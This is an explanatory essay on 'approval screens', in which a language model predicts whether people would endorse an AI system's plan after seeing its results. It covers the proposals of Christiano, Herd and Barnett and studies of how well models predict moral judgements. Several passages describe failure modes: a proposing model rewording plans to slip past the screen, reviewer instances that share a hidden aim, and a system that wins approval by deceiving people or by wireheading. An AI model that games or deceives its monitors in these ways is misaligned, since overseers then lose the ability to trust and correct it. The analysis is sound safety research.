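# Can a language model filter out harmful plans by predicting whether people would approve of them afterwards?

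## How the approval screen works and what would make it reliable

An approval screen uses a language model to check an AI system's plans. Before the system carries out a plan, the model estimates whether people would endorse the plan once they knew how it had turned out, and the system drops the plan if the estimate is too low. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives; ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Writers on AI safety have proposed several versions of the screen. *Is GPT-3 the death of the paperclip maximizer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has an AI system poll one or more simulated humans about each action it considers.

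An approval screen is appealing because nobody can list in advance everything a plan must not do, but most people recognise a bad result when they see one, and models learn from text full of such judgements. A model might be able to predict these judgements early enough to stop a harmful plan. Doing so requires several separate abilities, and a model may have one without the others.

### One plan through the screen

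Suppose a city's health department asks an AI system to halve cases of mosquito-borne disease within three years on a small budget. A language model, called the proposing model, generates a plan to treat storm drains, ponds and ditches every spring with a cheap pesticide that persists in soil, so that one round a year is enough. The plan's description gives the price, the schedule and the expected fall in cases.

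Next, the plan goes to the screening model, which predicts approval. This may be the same model as before with a different prompt (the text that tells a model what to do). The question might be, "Suppose the city has carried out this plan, and an average resident knows everything that followed from it. Would that resident endorse it?" Retroactive approval is the endorsement people give after seeing the consequences, while foresight approval is the endorsement they would give to the plan as described, before anything has happened.

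Designers then have to convert the screening model's answer into a number. This can be hard because an answer may start with an acknowledgment that the plan works and end with condemnation of it. They can use the probability that the model gives to "yes" as its next word, ask for a percentage, or put the question to many imaginary residents and count the replies. Ordinary software then compares the number with the approval threshold, the predicted probability of approval above which the screen accepts a plan. With a threshold of 0.7, the screen accepts a plan that scores 0.93 and rejects one that scores 0.41.

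A hidden harm is one that a plan would cause but that its description does not state. Suppose the pesticide plan goes ahead, and cases fall by more than half by the third summer. Rain carries the residue down through sandy soil, and in the twelfth year it reaches the groundwater that feeds the wells at the edge of the city. The illness from the water eventually outweighs the illness that the spraying prevented. This harm is hidden because the plan's description didn't mention the wells. A hidden harm doesn't require deceit, since groundwater may have played no part in how the proposing model produced the plan.

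The twelve years are my-city-could-do-this realistic rather than a philosopher's device.

The effects of land use may take decades to show up in groundwater, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's page *Pesticides in Groundwater*. *Multidecadal Change in Pesticide Concentrations Relative to Human Health Benchmarks*, a later USGS report, follows one well network in California's Central Valley, where farmers used the pesticide DBCP until regulators suspended its agricultural use in 1977. Half of the samples exceeded the legal limit for drinking water in 1993, and the share was still 15 percent in 2023.

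After rejecting a plan, the screen can stop there or ask the proposing model for another one. Either way, the rejection doesn't change the model itself. Seth Herd's *Internal independent review for language model agent* contrasts this kind of review, which vetoes or modifies a plan, with Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic. In Constitutional AI, a model also checks a proposed response against a written principle and redrafts it if it falls short, but the developers then train the model on the redrafted response. The difference matters because a model trained on a screen's verdicts can learn to produce whatever passes the screen.

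### What the screening model has learned to do

A language model first learns to predict the next word of existing text. This teaches it a lot about what people praise and regret, but it does not make the model answer with its best estimate. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth imagines someone asking GPT in a prompt whether "we" will be happy with the outcomes of a project. The model continues with the sort of text that would follow such a question on the internet, which may have nothing to do with whether anyone will actually be happy.

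The objection applies in full to a model that has had no other training, but developers now add more. In the best-known method, human raters repeatedly pick the better of two answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This makes the language model far more likely to treat a question as something to answer. It also pulls its answers towards what raters like to read, which can differ from what is true.

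Raters judge an answer when they read it, before they can see the consequences of acting on it, so a model learns about foresight approval from their ratings. It has to learn about retroactive approval mostly from text in which people look back on something, such as inquiries, memoirs and news reports. These sources cover only the consequences that somebody noticed.

### Four questions about the same plan

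The pesticide plan fulfils the request because it would halve cases on time and within budget. But moving every resident out of the city would also reduce the city's cases, so checking a plan against the wording of a request tells us little about whether the plan is good.

People would very likely approve of the plan now, because they would read about a low price and fewer sick neighbours but no drawbacks.

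Whether people would approve once they knew the results depends on when they are asked. They would approve in the third year, but probably not in the thirteenth, when the well tests are in the newspaper. A prompt that asks only how people would feel "afterwards" doesn't specify a date, so a screening model that answers for the third year has answered correctly. The prompt has to ask about all the results, including late ones.

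Here, a plan is harmful if it leaves the people it affects worse off, on the whole, than they would have been without it. By that definition, the pesticide plan is harmful even if nobody ever tests the water and the residents stay grateful for it all their lives. Conversely, a plan to release sterile mosquitoes might disgust people for years without hurting anyone.

The screen uses retroactive approval, meaning whether people would approve of a plan after seeing its results, as a stand-in for harm. A screening model can also slip into predicting foresight approval, meaning whether people would approve beforehand, simply by reacting to the plan's description. For most plans, such as repainting the town hall, neither substitution changes the verdict, so a long run of sensible answers can be misleading. The verdicts differ for plans with hidden harms, which are a large part of the reason for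 having a screen.

### The prediction as a formula

A comment under *Recent AI safety work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats approval as a yes-or-no matter and suggests training a model to output the probability of approval given the conditions, much as a shop predicts purchases. For a plan that nobody has yet carried out, the conditions are themselves uncertain, so the prediction has to average over them:

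P(approval | plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × P(approval | outcome), summed over all possible outcomes

The screen considers each way the plan could turn out. It multiplies the probability that the plan leads to that outcome by the probability that an average person who knew of the outcome would endorse the plan, then adds up the products. An outcome includes how the plan was carried out, since people may object to the means as well as the result.

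A screening model that gives a one-word answer doesn't necessarily compute such a sum internally, but the formula is useful for finding the source of a wrong answer.

This example uses invented numbers and assumes the pesticide plan has only two possible outcomes. The wells stay clean with probability 0.4, in which case 95 percent of people would approve afterwards, or become contaminated with probability 0.6, in which case 5 percent would. The correct prediction is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41, which is below a threshold of 0.7, so the screen rejects the plan.

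If the screening model underestimates the risk to the wells and puts the chance of contamination at 2 percent, the sum becomes 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.93, and the plan passes. The model's predictions of how people would react are accurate, but its estimate of the groundwater risk is wrong. People can make the same kind of error. According to USGS, the accepted view until the mid-1970s was that soil filtered out pesticides before they reached groundwater. A screening model limited to the literature available in 1970 would probably have repeated that view with confidence.

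Some hidden harms are even less directly connected to the plan. In August 2020, the pesticide Anvil 10+10 was sprayed from the air over parts of Massachusetts to reduce Eastern equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease, according to the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA began examining samples of the product for PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. In March 2021 it released test data showing that fluorinated plastic containers had contaminated a mosquito-control pesticide with PFAS. These findings do not show that the spraying polluted any groundwater, but they do show that harm can come from packaging, which someone reviewing a spraying plan would be unlikely to consider.

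The model can also predict the contamination correctly but misjudge how residents would react to it. If it still puts the chance of contamination at 0.6 but assumes that 70 percent of people would approve even then, because the disease was worse, its prediction rises to 0.80 and the plan passes again. Nobody can tell this error from a bad forecast about the water by looking only at the final number. To separate the two, an experimenter has to either describe the outcome and ask only whether people would approve, or ask only for the consequences.

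The screen can accept a harmful plan even when both estimates are correct, because people may approve of a plan that harms them. Predicting approval more accurately would not prevent this. For example, the residents may remember the epidemic vividly but never connect their later illnesses with the spraying, so most of them would endorse it. The plan itself can also keep them from discovering the harm, for instance by leaving the contractor who did the spraying to monitor the wells.

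The threshold also causes errors. At 0.4, the screen would accept the pesticide plan even with the correct prediction of 0.41. At 0.95, it would reject a safe alternative that scored 0.93. The formula also weighs outcomes by their probability but not by their size, and no threshold fully fixes this. Suppose a plan has a 5 percent chance of killing thousands of people, nobody would approve if that happened, and 95 percent would approve otherwise. Its predicted approval is about 0.90. A plan with a 5 percent chance of staining the pavements would score the same if people disliked the stains enough to withhold approval.

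The last source of error is selection pressure, the effect of searching many plans, or training a model, for high predicted approval. Suppose the screen wrongly accepts 2 percent of harmful plans, and a proposing model submits harmful plans until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes within fifty attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, which can lower or raise that chance. Fifty near-copies of a plan may all fail for the same reason, but a proposing model that sees the scores can learn which wording scores higher. Deleting the phrase about persistence in soil from the pesticide plan might well raise the plan's score without changing the spraying.

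### Misses, false rejections and average accuracy

The screen can be wrong in two ways. A miss is a harmful plan that it accepts, and the miss rate is the share of harmful plans it accepts. A miss can result in harm as serious as the loss of a water supply. A false rejection is a harmless plan that it turns down. False rejections waste time and block useful work, and if there are many, people will be tempted to switch the screen off.

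Accuracy, the share of all plans that the screen judges correctly, doesn't distinguish between accepting harmful plans and rejecting harmless ones. If 20 of 10,000 plans would do severe harm, a screen that accepts everything has an accuracy of 99.8 percent and a miss rate of 100 percent. A screen that catches 15 of the 20 but rejects 300 harmless plans has an accuracy of only about 97 percent, yet it is clearly better. The rarity of harmful plans therefore affects both what an accuracy score means and where to set the threshold.

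Evaluators can test the miss rate directly, but the samples will be small because the harms are rare. Catching all 20 severe plans in a test would be encouraging, but a screen that misses 14 percent of such plans would do the same about one time in twenty. The result also depends on which plans are in the test. Almost any screening model would do well on plans to poison reservoirs, because the descriptions state the harm. To learn whether the screen would stop the pesticide plan, evaluators need plans whose descriptions leave the harm out, and an independent way of knowing that the harm is there.

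## Who proposed the screen and why they expected it to work

In *Approval directed agents*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed choosing actions by predicted approval. He had set out the idea by 2016, before there were language models that could make the prediction. He wanted to avoid giving an advanced system a goal at all, whereas most people writing about AI risk then assumed it would pursue one and asked how to find a goal that wouldn't end in disaster.

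### Approval in place of a goal

Christiano's example has a human, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the easiest version to build, Arthur has a question-answering system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language, and a program uses it to estimate Hugh's rating of each action in turn. Nobody had such a system when Christiano wrote, but a modern chatbot can do roughly this job.

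Christiano preferred this design mainly because he expected its failures to be milder and easier to notice. A system with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has a motive to hide this. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur just does mediocre work, and somebody soon notices. Designers also have less to settle in advance, because they don't need Hugh's view of a situation until it arises. Christiano at first doubted that developers could get such an agent by searching blindly for systems that behave well, but he later withdrew that doubt in an added note.

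The drawback is that Arthur can't act on what Hugh can't see. At chess, it plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Hugh also rates actions before anything has happened, so this is foresight approval. It is a careful kind, because in *Abstract approval-direction* Christiano defined the quantity to maximise as how good the operator would consider an action "upon reflection". Reflection might lead Hugh to wonder where a long-lasting pesticide ends up, but it wouldn't give him the results of the well tests from the thirteenth year. In one variant, Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh may enter later, which is closer to retroactive approval. Christiano called this variant promising but wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high.

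He also saw that a yes-or-no rating can hide how serious a harm is. In one of his examples, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. An approval screen that uses only yes-or-no answers has the same problem.

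A commenter under Christiano's post objected that an agent that could try every sequence of actions on a simulated Hugh would eventually find one whose description brainwashes him into approving. The reply was that this requires a search over whole sequences and that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever generates the options, but that even a stupid generator will find actions he misjudges if it searches long enough. This is much less likely to happen with a screen that checks a single plan than with one that checks thousands.

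### From picking the best action to vetoing bad ones

The forum post mentioned earlier applied the idea to language models like OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared in 2020. The post addressed the problem of the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI system that pursues a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, with no grasp of what people want, and wrecks everything else in the process. GPT-3 imitated human writing so well that the post's author thought models could also imitate human common sense and ethical judgement. An AI system could use such a model to predict whether Jean-Luc Picard, a starship captain in *Star Trek*, would approve of turning everything into paperclips, and the model would predict that he wouldn't.

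The author meant the check only to stop grossly unintended decisions, not to guarantee the best ones. Nobody would have to write down a complete theory of ethics first. This aim is much more modest than Christiano's, and more believable. But the example makes the job look easier than it is, because its question already describes the catastrophe, while a real plan from a paperclip company would more likely concern something like a contract for steel wire.

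Jadon Schmitt, in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a stricter prompt that would require an AI system to get the approval of nearly every philosopher, including utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on total wellbeing, and defenders of animal rights. Schmitt argued that no awful plan could meet this condition, even if the system had to guess some of the philosophers' views. He thought the system could still cure diseases, because he couldn't imagine a philosopher who would object. He asked why this wouldn't solve outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI system a goal that would be safe for it to pursue.

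The pesticide plan's flaw is factual, so simulating philosophers with different values may not reveal it. If the model never connects the spraying with the wells, its simulated utilitarian and its simulated animal rights activist will both overlook the wells. Requiring unanimity would also reject many harmless plans. If each of 100 simulated philosophers had an independent 99 percent chance of approving a harmless plan, they would all approve it only about 37 percent of the time. Real opinions aren't independent, but a single philosopher who thinks it wrong to kill mosquitoes could block every version of the city's plan.

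Seth Herd's method, independent review, involves more work to establish the facts. He proposed it for language model agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly to make plans and carry them out with software tools. Once the agent has a plan, it starts a fresh instance of the model, which sees the plan but none of the discussion that led to it. Herd compares this to bringing in a newcomer to check a committee's work. The agent asks the fresh instance how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. It then asks other instances differently worded questions about how likely that side effect is, and averages their estimates. If the danger is likely and severe enough, the agent revises the plan or asks a human.

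With this procedure, the model could consider the groundwater before it imagines anyone's opinion. Herd also expected developers to accept the procedure, because they already want to know whether a plan will work and can add safety questions to the same review with little extra work. A plan made with harmful intent would have to outsmart several other instances. As long as nobody trains the agent on the reviewers' verdicts, nothing directly pushes it to fool them.

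Herd acknowledged several weaknesses. The instances come from the same model, so they can all overlook the same kinds of harm. Wording that presents a plan as very safe and beneficial might sway its reviewer. Developers will also be tempted to weaken a review that takes too long or rejects too many plans.

Herd hoped that elaborate prompting could overcome some of the blind spots, and pointed to Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a program prompts GPT-4, GPT-3's successor, to produce and evaluate many partial solutions. The method raised GPT-4's success rate on the game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, from 4 to 74 percent. Answers to that puzzle can be checked with simple arithmetic, but a model reviewing the pesticide plan has no comparable way to check its guess about the wells. Herd concluded that the review was not reliable enough for an agent to run without supervision, and he wanted it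 as one safeguard among several.

### Training a model on how plans turned out

All these proposals rely on a model's existing ability to predict approval. A comment on LessWrong suggested teaching models this ability. It was a response to *Decent plan prize announcement (1 paragraph, $1k)*, which offered money in January 2024 for a short plan to train and deploy an advanced model without getting killed by it.

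In the proposed exercise, the model reads a detailed description of a plan, product or law and predicts whether people will generally be happy with the results once they have tried it. It also estimates how happy they will be and gives its confidence in the forecast and its confidence that nothing terrible will happen. If it suggests changes, it must judge the changed version too. Some test cases would be so unfamiliar that the right answer is "I have no idea". An agent using the trained model would drop a plan with a bad or unclear forecast and look for another. If the forecast was hopeful but uncertain, the agent would start with a small trial.

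This idea is the closest of these to an approval screen, because the model would learn from retroactive approval itself. The commenter admitted the data would be hard to get. Product descriptions paired with Amazon reviews would be easy to collect but not very good. Local government minutes could show what a council proposed and how it voted, and later records could show how the decision polled one to five years on and whether the council repealed it. Companies have similar records of their projects. The documents for one project may be dated a year or more apart, so somebody would have to combine them into one chronological history. The model would then be trained to predict the second half of the history from the first.

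Such histories would have to cover many years for a model to learn about late regrets. People polled in the fifth year would call the pesticide plan a success, because the residue would not reach the wells for another seven years. The records also contain little information about plans that a cautious official turned down, because nobody found out how those would have gone.

According to *Decent plan prize winner & highlights*, the prize went to Lovre for a different idea, which was to spend as much time and computing power on attacking the model to find its flaws and on making it safer as on training it. Training would pause during the checks.

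The commenter also wanted the model to act on its forecasts, and suspected this would be fairly easy to train because most of the people whose writing it learns from aren't sociopaths. Others had been arguing for years about this step from forecasting to acting.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett gave the fullest case for using a language model's judgement. He addressed it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who were associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had long argued that making advanced AI safe would be extremely difficult.

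His argument starts from a problem that MIRI called value identification. Solving it requires a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is. Yudkowsky had illustrated the difficulty with a wish to get your mother out of a burning building. If you wish only for her to be farther from the building, a genie can grant the wish by throwing her out. A better wish would have to cover her health too, and then all the many other things you care about. Soares made a similar point in 2017 with the magic broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room because Mickey Mouse told it only to fill a cauldron.

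Barnett then distinguishes having such a function from having a system that merely understands human values. A system that only understands them might lie about an outcome or stay silent, so nobody could rely on it for an answer. He says GPT-4's answers show openly and in plain words which outcomes are good and which are bad, with a fidelity approaching that of an average human. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a successor about any outcome and use its replies as a value function about as good as a human's judgement. If so, one of the two problems that MIRI had considered hard was turning out easier than expected, and its researchers should be more hopeful.

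The other problem is getting an AI system to care about the function's output, and Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares. He also does not say that MIRI expected advanced AI to misunderstand people, and he added a warning at the top of the post because so many readers thought he did.

His evidence is mostly the experience that GPT-4 gives sensible answers. He provides no set of test cases or error rate, although he did offer to consider a bet on how near-future systems would do. Bensinger had acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee such good language skills so early.

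Even if Barnett were right about everything, an approval screen would also need a way to predict a plan's outcome, because his function only takes outcomes as input. In the formula given earlier, he supplies P(approval | outcome) but not P(outcome | plan).

### Whether the model has to care

Yudkowsky replied in a comment under Barnett's post that he had never thought, since 1996, that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He argued that the difficulty is getting human values into the system's preferences, and that the complexity of those values makes this harder because there is more to get exactly right. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine.

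Barnett replied that Yudkowsky was refuting a claim Barnett hadn't made, but he accepted another commenter's summary of the discussion. In that summary, Barnett argues that a very short piece of code can now point to roughly human values, because it only has to call GPT and ask what is good, while Yudkowsky argues that the code doesn't make any AI system care about the answer.

Somebody then pointed out that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short, and that nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone lacks the context, couldn't absorb all of it, and thinks far more slowly than the system that is calling. A language model inside the system would have none of these limitations.

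Phoning a random resident is a fairly good analogy for a screen that only vetoes plans. If a city called one resident before every project, described the project and its results, and dropped it if the resident was appalled, it would waste a lot of time. It would also avoid some terrible projects, whether or not the resident cared about the city. Similarly, the screening model only has to predict well and report its prediction honestly, because ordinary software reads the prediction and stops the plan. The objection that a model can know what people value without caring about it is much stronger against a system that is supposed to pursue human values by itself.

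Some of the objection still applies to honest reporting, because Barnett's distinction allows for a system that understands what people value and lies about it. If the proposing model has some aim of its own, a fresh instance of the same model may well share it and could recommend the plan for that reason. Herd's review protects against bad reasoning that builds up during a conversation, but much less against a tendency the model has from the start. He did suggest using different kinds of model as reviewers, which would help as long as they didn't all have the same tendency.

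Another commenter on Barnett's post doubted that a better understanding of the world makes a model more likely to have good values. As a model's picture of the world improves, good and bad goals alike take less information to specify in terms of that picture. The outcome depends on which goal is simplest among those that would do well in training. The commenter thought pure prediction might be simpler to specify than human values, which would help a screen because it needs a predictor, not a benevolent agent. But a model with a hidden aim could also do well in training by behaving as its trainers want, and the commenter was unsure whether pure prediction is simpler than that.

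Later in the discussion, Yudkowsky restated his view, writing that no sane approach would put a language model's picture of human moral talk in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather instil properties such as low impact, a tendency to change little beyond what the task requires, and he didn't think training text contained them. Someone objected that people write about such properties all the time. Whether or not training text contains them, a model that can only veto plans is in charge of much less than Yudkowsky had in mind, because it can't choose which plan to carry out.

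Bensinger asked for concrete ways in which good language skills would help. Someone suggested that developers could make AI systems reason in text that people can read, but he doubted that this solved a major part of the problem. An approval screen would be another modest answer to his question.

### Which values the model reports

Even an honest screening model could report the wrong values. Barnett's value function reflects ordinary people's judgements, as a survey would, and those judgements can differ from what the same people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky uses the term "coherent extrapolated volition" for what humanity would want under such ideal conditions. Barnett considers achieving it desirable but not necessary for survival. He points out that Yudkowsky's essay on wishes was about the judgements that "you would make", and that Yudkowsky later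 said the difficulty was getting an AI that doesn't kill literally everyone.

Christiano's agents are closer to the ideal because Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after long consideration. But a commenter on a related discussion noted that Arthur then also has to learn what counts as long consideration, which may be no easier than learning the values.

Much of this gap doesn't matter for a veto, because ordinary people and their wiser selves would both reject a plan that kills everyone. The two standards differ on plans such as releasing sterile mosquitoes, which might disgust people who would accept it on reflection, or a popular scheme that harms people the voters rarely think about. A veto based on ordinary approval would wrongly reject the first and might wrongly allow the second. The gap is a bigger problem for a system that maximises ordinary approval, because it searches for the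 highest-scoring plan, which may be one that ordinary people are badly mistaken about.

The last reply comes from a separate exchange about using simulated approval to train a more powerful AI system. A commenter argued that because language models learn to predict text, a model would repeat the dominant theory of human values even if it had picked up that people really value something else. The commenter added that even perfect predictions wouldn't be enough, because a system trained to win approval might get it by deceiving people or by wireheading, which means seizing control of the signal that records the approval. The reply was only that this approach still sounded much less likely to kill everyone than a paperclip maximizer, and might be worth trying if time ran short.

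Deception and wireheading matter most when the system gains something from a high score, and it has little to gain from a screen that only rejects plans. Repeating the dominant theory is a more serious problem for a veto, because it makes the prediction itself wrong. For example, many residents may have written letters saying they would never forgive the loss of the old market hall, even though most people who use its replacement end up liking it. A model that relies on those letters will reject a harmless plan. The model may also accept a harmful plan, such as a new bypass that newspapers praise, if the families living beside it never write to them.

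Training on later polls and repeals, as the LessWrong commenter proposed, would help with this because those records show how people reacted, not how writers expected them to. An experimenter can also look for the error by describing the same outcome to a model and a group of people and comparing their verdicts.

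## How well models predict people's verdicts on a described outcome

Screening is easiest when the prompt states the plan's outcome, for example that the pesticide got into the wells. The model then only has to estimate the term P(approval | outcome) in the earlier formula. If models estimate this term badly, better forecasts of outcomes won't make the screen work.

Psychologists have tested something close to this because surveys are slow and expensive, and they would like to know whether a model could replace human respondents. They give a model questions that people have already answered and compare the two sets of answers.

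### Predicting the average

In July 2023, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, compared GPT-3.5 with human raters on 464 short moral scenarios from five published papers, such as yelling at a server, stealing a parking space or saving someone from an oncoming car. After seeing 16 rated examples, the model rated each scenario on a scale from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. The researchers checked that GPT-3.5 hadn't simply memorised the scenarios, but they still called the result an anecdote.

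They also suggested that the task might suit a language model because moral judgements depend heavily on a few features that are easy to pick up from text, such as whether somebody acted on purpose, whether there was damage and whether the victim was vulnerable. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model didn't, and it rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The pesticide plan also involves competing intuitions, because it saves some people from disease and makes others ill.

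Newer models have since passed a similar test on everyday manners. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations into 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They had 555 Americans rate how appropriate these were from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings per scenario. Then they asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average ratings, which is close to what a screening model has to do. Its estimates accounted for 89 percent of the variation between scenarios, a correlation of about 0.94, and were closer to the average than any single participant's ratings. When the researchers repeated the test with three other models in August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 percent of the participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0 percent.

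The comparison slightly favors the models, because they guessed the average opinion while each participant gave their own. It still shows that a model can predict a population's typical view better than a typical member's own opinion does. A city might therefore judge what residents would tolerate more accurately by asking GPT-5 than by relying on one official's sense of it, at least for everyday behavior such as belching in an elevator.

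A screen also has to predict how much a particular fact, such as the news that the wells are contaminated, changes people's minds. Survey experiments measure this by giving randomly assigned groups different texts and comparing their average answers. The difference is called the treatment effect. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covers 70 such experiments, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants in the United States. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond, and calculated the effects from the simulated answers. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

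A later version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations remained high for experiments whose results were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have been recalling them. Correlations were lower for 15 megastudies (very large experiments that compare many treatments at once), but pooled expert forecasts did about as badly.

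Predictions get worse when the effect of one fact depends on another. People might forgive the city for contaminating the wells if nobody could have known about the risk, but not if officials had ignored a warning. Statisticians call this an interaction, and they call the average effect of a single fact a main effect. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 repeat 154 psychology experiments, and it reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. Verdicts on real plans often depend on interactions, because people care about who knew what, who paid and whether anyone apologised.

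### What a high correlation leaves out

The correlation between predicted and actual approval depends mostly on whether the model can tell outcomes with high approval from outcomes with low approval. The invented numbers below give the share of people who approve of each of eight outcomes once they know about it, and a model's prediction of that share.

| Outcome | People who approve | Model's prediction |
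|---|---|---|
| A new playground opens | 95% | 95% |
| The town hall gets a coat of paint | 90% | 92% |
| The library opens on Sundays | 85% | 88% |
| Waiting times at the clinic fall | 80% | 84% |
| A bypass clears the centre of traffic and keeps 300 families awake | 35% | 75% |
| A contractor bribes the mayor | 10% | 8% |
| Sewage gets into the river | 5% | 4% |
| A new bridge collapses | 2% | 2% |

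The correlation is 0.95, the same as in Dillion and colleagues' study, and the average error is only 6.5 percentage points. But a screen with a threshold of 0.7 would accept the bypass, which barely a third of people eventually approve of. This mistake has little effect on the correlation or the average error because the other seven outcomes are obvious, and it would have even less effect if the list included more obvious outcomes.

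A constant error doesn't lower the correlation. If a model rated every outcome one point too high, its correlation with people's ratings would still be 1, but a screen that used it would wrongly pass plans whose outcomes people rated less than one point below the threshold.

In Strimling and colleagues' data, GPT-4.5 made errors as large as the one in the table. It predicted an average of 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72, and 2.73 for reading in church, which people rated 6.43. Its prediction for running at a football game was too high, at 7.77 when the average was 4.55. These are some of the worst of 555 predictions, but a screen that checks thousands of plans will regularly make errors this large. The errors were also correlated across models from different companies, so a second model would often make the same mistake.

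Models look worse when judged only by the size of their errors. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment, led by Matthew Grizzard, that compared two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. One model gave only nine different scores and the other gave 16, while the human averages had 57 different values. A filter that uses a score threshold cannot accept one outcome and reject another with the same score, even if people see the two as very different.

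A model can also miss a difference that people see between two actions, even when its ratings correlate highly with theirs. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing a health insurer for treatments that never happened. The doctor either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and 125 people rated the doctor's character, and each model's average ratings for the four versions had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the human averages. But Llama-3.1-8B, with a correlation of 0.92, rated staying silent and going to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08 out of 6. With only four averages to compare, even a high correlation is weak evidence. Across all five models, the typical gap between a model's average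 rating and the human one was between 1.1 and 1.4 points on the six-point scale.

### Predicting how many people approve

The screen needs the share of people who approve of an outcome, which can't be worked out from the average rating alone. Suppose people rate outcomes from −4 to +4, and any rating above zero counts as approval. If everyone rates an outcome +1, the average is 1 and everyone approves. If 62.5 percent of people rate it +4 and the rest rate it −4, the average is also 1, but only 62.5 percent approve. A screen with an approval threshold of 0.7 should accept the first outcome and reject the second, but it couldn't distinguish them using a model that predicted only averages, however accurately.

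Repeated answers from one model vary much less than answers from different people, so asking a model many times and counting the replies is an unreliable way to estimate the share of people who would approve. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) put each question to the models ten times. For a scenario about a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners, people's ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.19 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.11 for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For a scenario about executing surrendering soldiers, people's ratings had a standard deviation of 2.37, while GPT-4o-mini gave the lowest possible rating every time.

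In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5. They could analyse only eight, because in the other six, different runs gave nearly the same answer to questions about politics or moral philosophy, as if there were a correct one.

When a model exaggerates how much people agree, the screen's errors depend on its approval threshold. Suppose 60 percent of residents would approve of an outcome, but 95 out of 100 simulated residents approve because that is the most common view. A screen that requires 70 percent approval would wrongly pass the plan. If only 40 percent would approve and nearly all the simulated residents disapprove, the same screen would correctly reject it. With any threshold above one half, then, the screen will wrongly accept some outcomes that a modest majority likes,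 and with a threshold below one half, it will wrongly reject some that a large minority likes.

Giving each simulated resident a short description, such as an age and a job, may have little effect on the answers. Wu and Dreher gave their simulated respondents an age, a gender and, for some, student status, to match the human samples. An age difference of nearly 16 years changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points on the six-point scale, and usually by less than 0.10. They could not say how much age affected people's ratings in the original study, because individual details were unavailable. They also cite a larger comparison by Xie and colleagues, in which 15 models answered questions from seven major social surveys and gave too narrow a range of answers.

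Models do better when they have much more information about the people they are meant to simulate. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes an experiment in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85 percent as often as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If somebody gave the same answer 80 percent of the time, for example, the simulation would match about 68 percent of the time. However, a city would need to interview its residents before it could simulate them, and it could use those interviews to ask about the plan directly.

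Another option is to train a model on individual answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million responses by 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and trained models on them. On studies left out of training, the best model's predictions were 36 percent better aligned with the distribution of human answers. A designer who wanted the screening model to predict what percentage of people would approve could reasonably start with a model of this kind, since ordinary chatbots are not trained to predict how people's answers are distributed.

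### Particular groups and countries

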